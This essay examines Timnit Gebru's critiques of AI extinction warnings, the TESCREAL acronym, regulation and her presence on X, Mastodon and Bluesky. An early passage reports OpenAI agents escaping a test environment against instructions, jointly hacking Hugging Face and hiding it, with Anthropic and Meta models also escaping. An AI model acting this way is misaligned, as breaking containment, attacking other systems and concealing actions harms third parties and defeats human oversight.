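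Leigh Phillips had argued something similar from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that suspicion is reasonable after cryptocurrency and the metaverse, which many of the same Silicon Valley circles appeared to be selling, and after decades of failed predictions of doom, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes. But in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a real wolf does come, and the earlier false alarms have made people slower to act. Phillips concludes that people should keep checking the evidence.

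Phillips's main evidence was an incident at OpenAI. A large group of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. They reached the open internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also escaped during tests.

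The break-in at the software company shows that an AI system can do damage its makers had forbidden without being a god or understanding anything in the sense meant in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, and the break-in falls far short of answering the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asked on X what the mechanism would be. The probability of extinction remains a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree widely. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

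### Whether the warnings distract

Marcus agrees with Gebru that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and thinks the constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Alex Turner's career complicates this view. Turner, an AI safety researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, at a large financial cost to himself. He still ranks the risk of extinction higher. Weapons are a present harm, and military contracts are among the things Gebru accuses the companies of chasing. Turner's case shows that a person can hold the fear she calls a distraction and still give up a lot over a harm she cares about. But he is only one person, and her complaint in WIRED was about where a whole movement sends its money.

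The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that the list of "real" harms keeps changing, and that AI capable of improving itself would make those harms worse. Her first point may be fair to AI's critics as a group, but it is not very fair to Gebru. In 2021 Gebru and her co-authors wrote about energy use and about web text that overrepresents dominant views. In August 2026 she was still saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views", in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning*, and in November she and Duran discussed the environmental cost of data centres. Piper's second point is better. If a company can already use a biased system against people who cannot appeal, a much more capable system in the same hands would probably be worse for them. Someone who cares only about present victims therefore has a reason to care how powerful the next systems are.

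In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about catastrophic risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but much weaker evidence about legislatures and foundations, which have limited hearing time and grant money to divide among causes. Gebru's complaint is more convincing there. Even so, Phillips describes activists on the left organizing against data centres over water, energy and emissions in the same weeks that extinction was widely covered in the news.

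### Whether fear sells

Gebru told Duran that the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" because OpenAI and Anthropic were planning share offerings and wanted defence contracts. This is plausible, since the claim that a product might overpower humanity also implies to investors that it is exceptional.

In the same interview, Gebru says she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human and AI could. The story shows, as she intends, that such talk is old. But the talk probably didn't start as advertising for OpenAI's products, because OpenAI did not exist until December 2015 and had nothing to sell for years afterwards.

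People inside the laboratories also insist that the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that his colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Marcus rejects the forecast but thought Coxon was in a position to report what people at the two companies were thinking. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

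If a company keeps its best product off the market because it fears the product, that makes little sense as a sales strategy. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Warnings can help a company's business even when the people making them are sincere, and Gebru partly concedes the sincerity when she says of the billionaires, "They want to save the world, right?" Her argument therefore depends on the warnings' effects, but she has made that claim hard to test. She told Duran that the companies had stepped up the rhetoric because of their coming share offerings and, at nearly the same point in the interview, that they were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO". If the warnings serve the companies whether or not they go public, nothing the companies do could count against her claim. Anthropic went public two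 weeks after Duran published the interview.

### Who gets the rules they want

Gebru's last claim is that the fear leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. By early 2024 she was discussing AI companies' influence on regulation in The Nation's podcast *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. It became her main theme in October 2026, when she had a good example from the previous month. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety standards. Gebru told Democracy Now! that the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws".

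She is right that voluntary standards are weak, but it is harder to show that the extinction warnings produced them. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Trump praised "the most brilliant people in the world" and promised to keep America's lead. That is an argument for leaving the industry alone whether or not anyone fears it. Meanwhile, the people most afraid of extinction were asking for something the companies could hardly have wanted, as the bill from Sanders and Casar shows.

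Gebru's alternative, existing liability law, deserves more attention than it gets from either side. Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, so courts know how to handle cases like the attack on Hugging Face without a new theory of superintelligence. Making companies pay for small disasters would also give them a reason to prevent larger ones. But liability applies only after the damage, and someone must be left to sue. It offers no remedy for a catastrophe that kills most people, so those who expect one want licences, pauses or bans beforehand.

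The November midterm elections were a better test of who gains politically from the fear. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. If extinction warnings served the industry, both sets of groups should have done well. Duran, introducing his interview with Gebru two days after the vote, called it a "crushing blow to Silicon Valley's dreams of eternal dominance".

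Transformer also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Any new law will need Trump's signature, and the companies may still get rules they like. If they do, Gebru will have been right about the outcome, though the people she calls doomers will have spent the year campaigning against it.

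## The account's reach and its partial move to Mastodon and Bluesky

Gebru has kept her X account through these disputes but now also posts on Mastodon and Bluesky, two networks that give a single owner less control over what people say and see.

### Three networks

X is a single service that Musk has controlled since October 2022. The company decides who may post and what counts as abuse, and its ranking software largely determines how many people see each post. Mastodon is free software that anyone can install on their own server. Each server's administrators set its rules, and the servers exchange posts, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. Readers see posts in the order they arrive. A user who falls out with the administrators can move to another server and usually take their followers along.

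Bluesky is less centralized than X but more centralized than Mastodon. It began as a project inside Twitter. The company that now runs it operates most of the network, but outsiders can host accounts and build their own feeds and moderation tools. Bluesky dropped its invitation system in early February 2024 and had nearly 5 million sign-ups about a week later, according to *Bluesky’s challenge to Elon Musk’s X is gaining momentum* (Meyer, 2024).

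Gebru's Mastodon account is on a server run by her own institute, DAIR, so Musk cannot suspend her there. The account's number, which encodes its creation time, dates it to 4 November 2022, eight days after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. By August 2026 Gebru had posted there about 5,210 times, or nearly four times a day, counting replies and reposts. Her posts there include the 2023 thread against Bengio.

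Gebru was on Bluesky by March 2025. By August 2026 the Bluesky app Flashes listed her under a handle from Blacksky, a project led by Black users that runs its own part of the network.

The evidence that she wanted to leave X altogether is thin. Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Expresses Desire to Transition from Twitter to Alternative Platforms* (2025) describes a post of 3 March 2025 in which she said so. The article first says she was considering a move, then that she had announced one. It also attributes a 3.2% rise in a cryptocurrency within half an hour to her post, and gives Bitcoin's price as $48,000 on a day when it traded above $80,000. However, the article reproduces her display name at the time, which pointed to her Mastodon and Bluesky accounts, so it probably drew on a real post.

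Gebru stayed on X. She posted there about MacAskill in January 2026 and about Sanders in May, and her display name still directs people to her Mastodon and Bluesky accounts. The link for ordering her book on her Mastodon profile uses X's link shortener, presumably because she copied the text from X.

### The audience

Gebru's larger audience on X is an obvious reason to stay. She had about 171,800 followers there in June 2026, nearly five times the roughly 36,100 she had on Mastodon that August. Adding the two figures would count some people twice. Her Mastodon profile is also set to stay out of search engines, which makes it harder for strangers to find.

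A follower count is an imprecise measure of reach because some followers have stopped using the site and X shows a given post to only some of the rest. A post that other people share can also travel well beyond the author's followers. View counts are a better measure of reach, but they don't measure agreement. Torres reproduced a post about the midterm elections in a newsletter, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), when the post had 2,870 views and 118 likes, or about one like for every 24 views. Viewers who didn't press like may have agreed, disagreed or scrolled past.

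The makeup of Gebru's audience is a better indication of her possible influence. The news aggregator Digg publishes a list of people in AI who follow her on X, including many researchers, some of whom work at the laboratories she attacks. These researchers may only want to know what a prominent critic is saying, but her posts can at least reach people who build AI systems.

On Bluesky, Gebru might find fewer of the people she criticizes. In late 2024 a developer at Hugging Face released a dataset of Bluesky posts, and angry users put many of the company's researchers on blocklists, which let people block everyone listed at once. Yan, in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, thought that many other accounts discussing machine learning had ended up on such lists, including Yan's own. This is only one episode, but it suggests that a critic of the AI industry will meet more agreement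 on Bluesky and have less chance to argue with people in the industry.

### What she posts about

Digg also used an automated tool to sort 200 of Gebru's recent X posts into categories. The largest were "AI Safety Marketing" (25.2%) and "TESCREAL Critique" (24.3%), followed by "Anthropic Hypocrisy" (8.4%) and "Eugenics In Tech" (6.6%). The remaining 35.5% included subjects outside tech, such as the 2020 to 2022 war in the Tigray region of northern Ethiopia, where Ethiopian and Eritrean troops fought Tigrayan forces.

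These figures look more precise than they are. Digg has not disclosed its method. If it had put each of the 200 posts into one category, every share would be a multiple of 0.5%. None of the four is, so Digg's method must have split posts between subjects, given some more weight than others, or left some out. The categories also overlap, because a post calling Anthropic's safety work a sales pitch would fit at least two of them. The label "Anthropic Hypocrisy" is also worded as if Gebru's criticism were correct.

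The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 200 posts would have a margin of error of about six percentage points for a share of 25%, and Digg took recent posts, whose subjects depend on the news. The order of the top two categories is therefore not meaningful. Well over half of her posts were plausibly about the AI industry and its ideologies. None of the four categories covers face recognition or unrepresentative data, the subjects of her best-known research, so someone who knows Gebru only from X may have a lopsided idea of her work.

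### The acronym spreads

"TESCREAL" was in circulation well before the paper on it came out. By June 2023, according to Torres, the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated the word, and *The Washington Spectator* had run an article explaining it. For a while, Andreessen's Twitter profile read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList", an ironic use that still put his critics' word in front of his own followers.

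This early spread is the best evidence of the account's influence. Journalists had no published paper to read, so they must have picked up the word from posts, talks, drafts and one another. Gebru's posts were only one source, since her conference talk and Torres's own promotion also helped the word spread.

On 15 November 2023, Wikipedia's editors decided to merge the article on TESCREAL into the one on Gebru, doubting that the word deserved its own article. One editor complained that nearly all the sources merely reported that Gebru and Torres used the acronym. The editor thought the only source with any depth was the piece in which Hughes and Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory. Others answered that a self-published attack had no place in the biography of a living person, and the *Financial Times* article stayed in instead. The first editor had a point, since in 2023 the word was used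 much more widely than it was seriously discussed. TESCREAL had no article of its own in June 2024, but it has one now, with sources ranging from *Scientific American* to *Charlie Hebdo*.

In October 2026 the acronym TESCREAL appeared in three very different outlets within two weeks. Mathur (2026) explained it in *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College London's student newspaper, *Felix*. In the conservative Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) described it as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism" in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*. A day later the Reactionary Politics Research Network published *Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026), which argues that technology leaders' talk of an AI apocalypse conceals reactionary aims.

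Wallens's argument is close to Gebru's. Sammons shares her view that the movement resembles a religion, but a Catholic can object to a rival faith without accepting anything she says about eugenics or marginalized groups. People who use the acronym do not necessarily accept the history behind it, and others who criticize the same targets may not have been influenced by it at all. Mathur begins with a September post from an X account linked to the US Department of War, which declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", a position the Pentagon is unlikely to have taken from Gebru.

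In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complained that newspapers and broadcasters still give space to people such as Bostrom, and that many journalists seem to know little about the TESCREAL worldview. Torres named three who do know about it, including Kelsey Piper. But Piper has criticized the argument that extinction warnings distract from "real" harms, so knowing more about TESCREAL would not necessarily make journalists more sympathetic. A week later Torres wrote of founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", as yet unnamed, and hoped that the young progressives just elected to Congress would listen to it.

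### In research

In April 2025 the research institute Data & Society hosted a discussion between Gebru, Torres and Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* traces today's data industry back to how early eugenicists collected and used data. Chan's work gives some separate support to the idea that eugenics influenced the technology industry, though it focuses more on data and prediction than on the ambition to build AGI.

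Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' 2025 paper against AGI as a research goal relies less on the argument, citing Gebru and Torres alongside several other works that question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI. The paper's own case doesn't depend on that citation. It describes six "traps" for researchers, including the false impression that everyone means the same thing by AGI and the habit of chasing top scores on popular tests.

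The TESCREAL argument matters much more in *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society. They argue that AI safety leaves out anti-Black racism because of the field's intellectual roots, which they link to eugenics by citing Gebru and Torres. To measure the omission, they had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,290 in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

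Some of this gap comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Each paper could go into only one category. They defined ethics to include discrimination, and safety as work on problems like misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. But a safety paper could still have mentioned race in passing, and almost none did.

The growth figures support Gebru's complaint that safety is taking up more of the field's attention. They aren't evidence about eugenics, because researchers who define their subject as catastrophe would tend to leave out discrimination regardless of what the field's founders believed. The study measures what safety papers contain, and its explanation comes from Gebru and Torres.

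### The award and the book

On 30 September 2026 the Stockholm foundation Right Livelihood named Gebru as one of the four winners of its annual award, often called the alternative Nobel. The founder, Jakob von Uexkull, paid for the award in 1980 by selling part of his stamp collection, after the Nobel Foundation turned down proposals for new prizes in environmental protection and development. The prize is worth a million Swedish kronor, about €88,000, according to Demokraatti's *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan* (2026). The other winners were a Pakistani human rights lawyer, a movement of women farmers in Southern Africa and a Georgian lawyers' association. The foundation chose the four from 200 nominations, as ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported.

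The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". It mentions neither her account nor TESCREAL. The first phrase could cover her posts, but it fits her dispute with Google at least as well, and the second seems to describe DAIR. She was famous before the acronym existed. *Nature* named her one of ten people who shaped science in 2021, and *Time* named her one of the 100 most influential people of 2022. The account probably helped most at the beginning, by making her dismissal from Google public.

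Her book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due from Verso on 2 March 2027. Verso describes it as "part autobiography, part manifesto" and promotes her as an insider who worked for major technology companies. Scientific American's author page, *Stories by Timnit Gebru*, gives an earlier title, *The View from Somewhere*, and an earlier publisher, One Signal. The life story Verso is selling began long before she attacked effective altruism on Twitter, so the book owes more to her career than to her posts. Her Mastodon and Bluesky accounts do help to sell it, as both profiles begin with the title and an invitation to order a copy.
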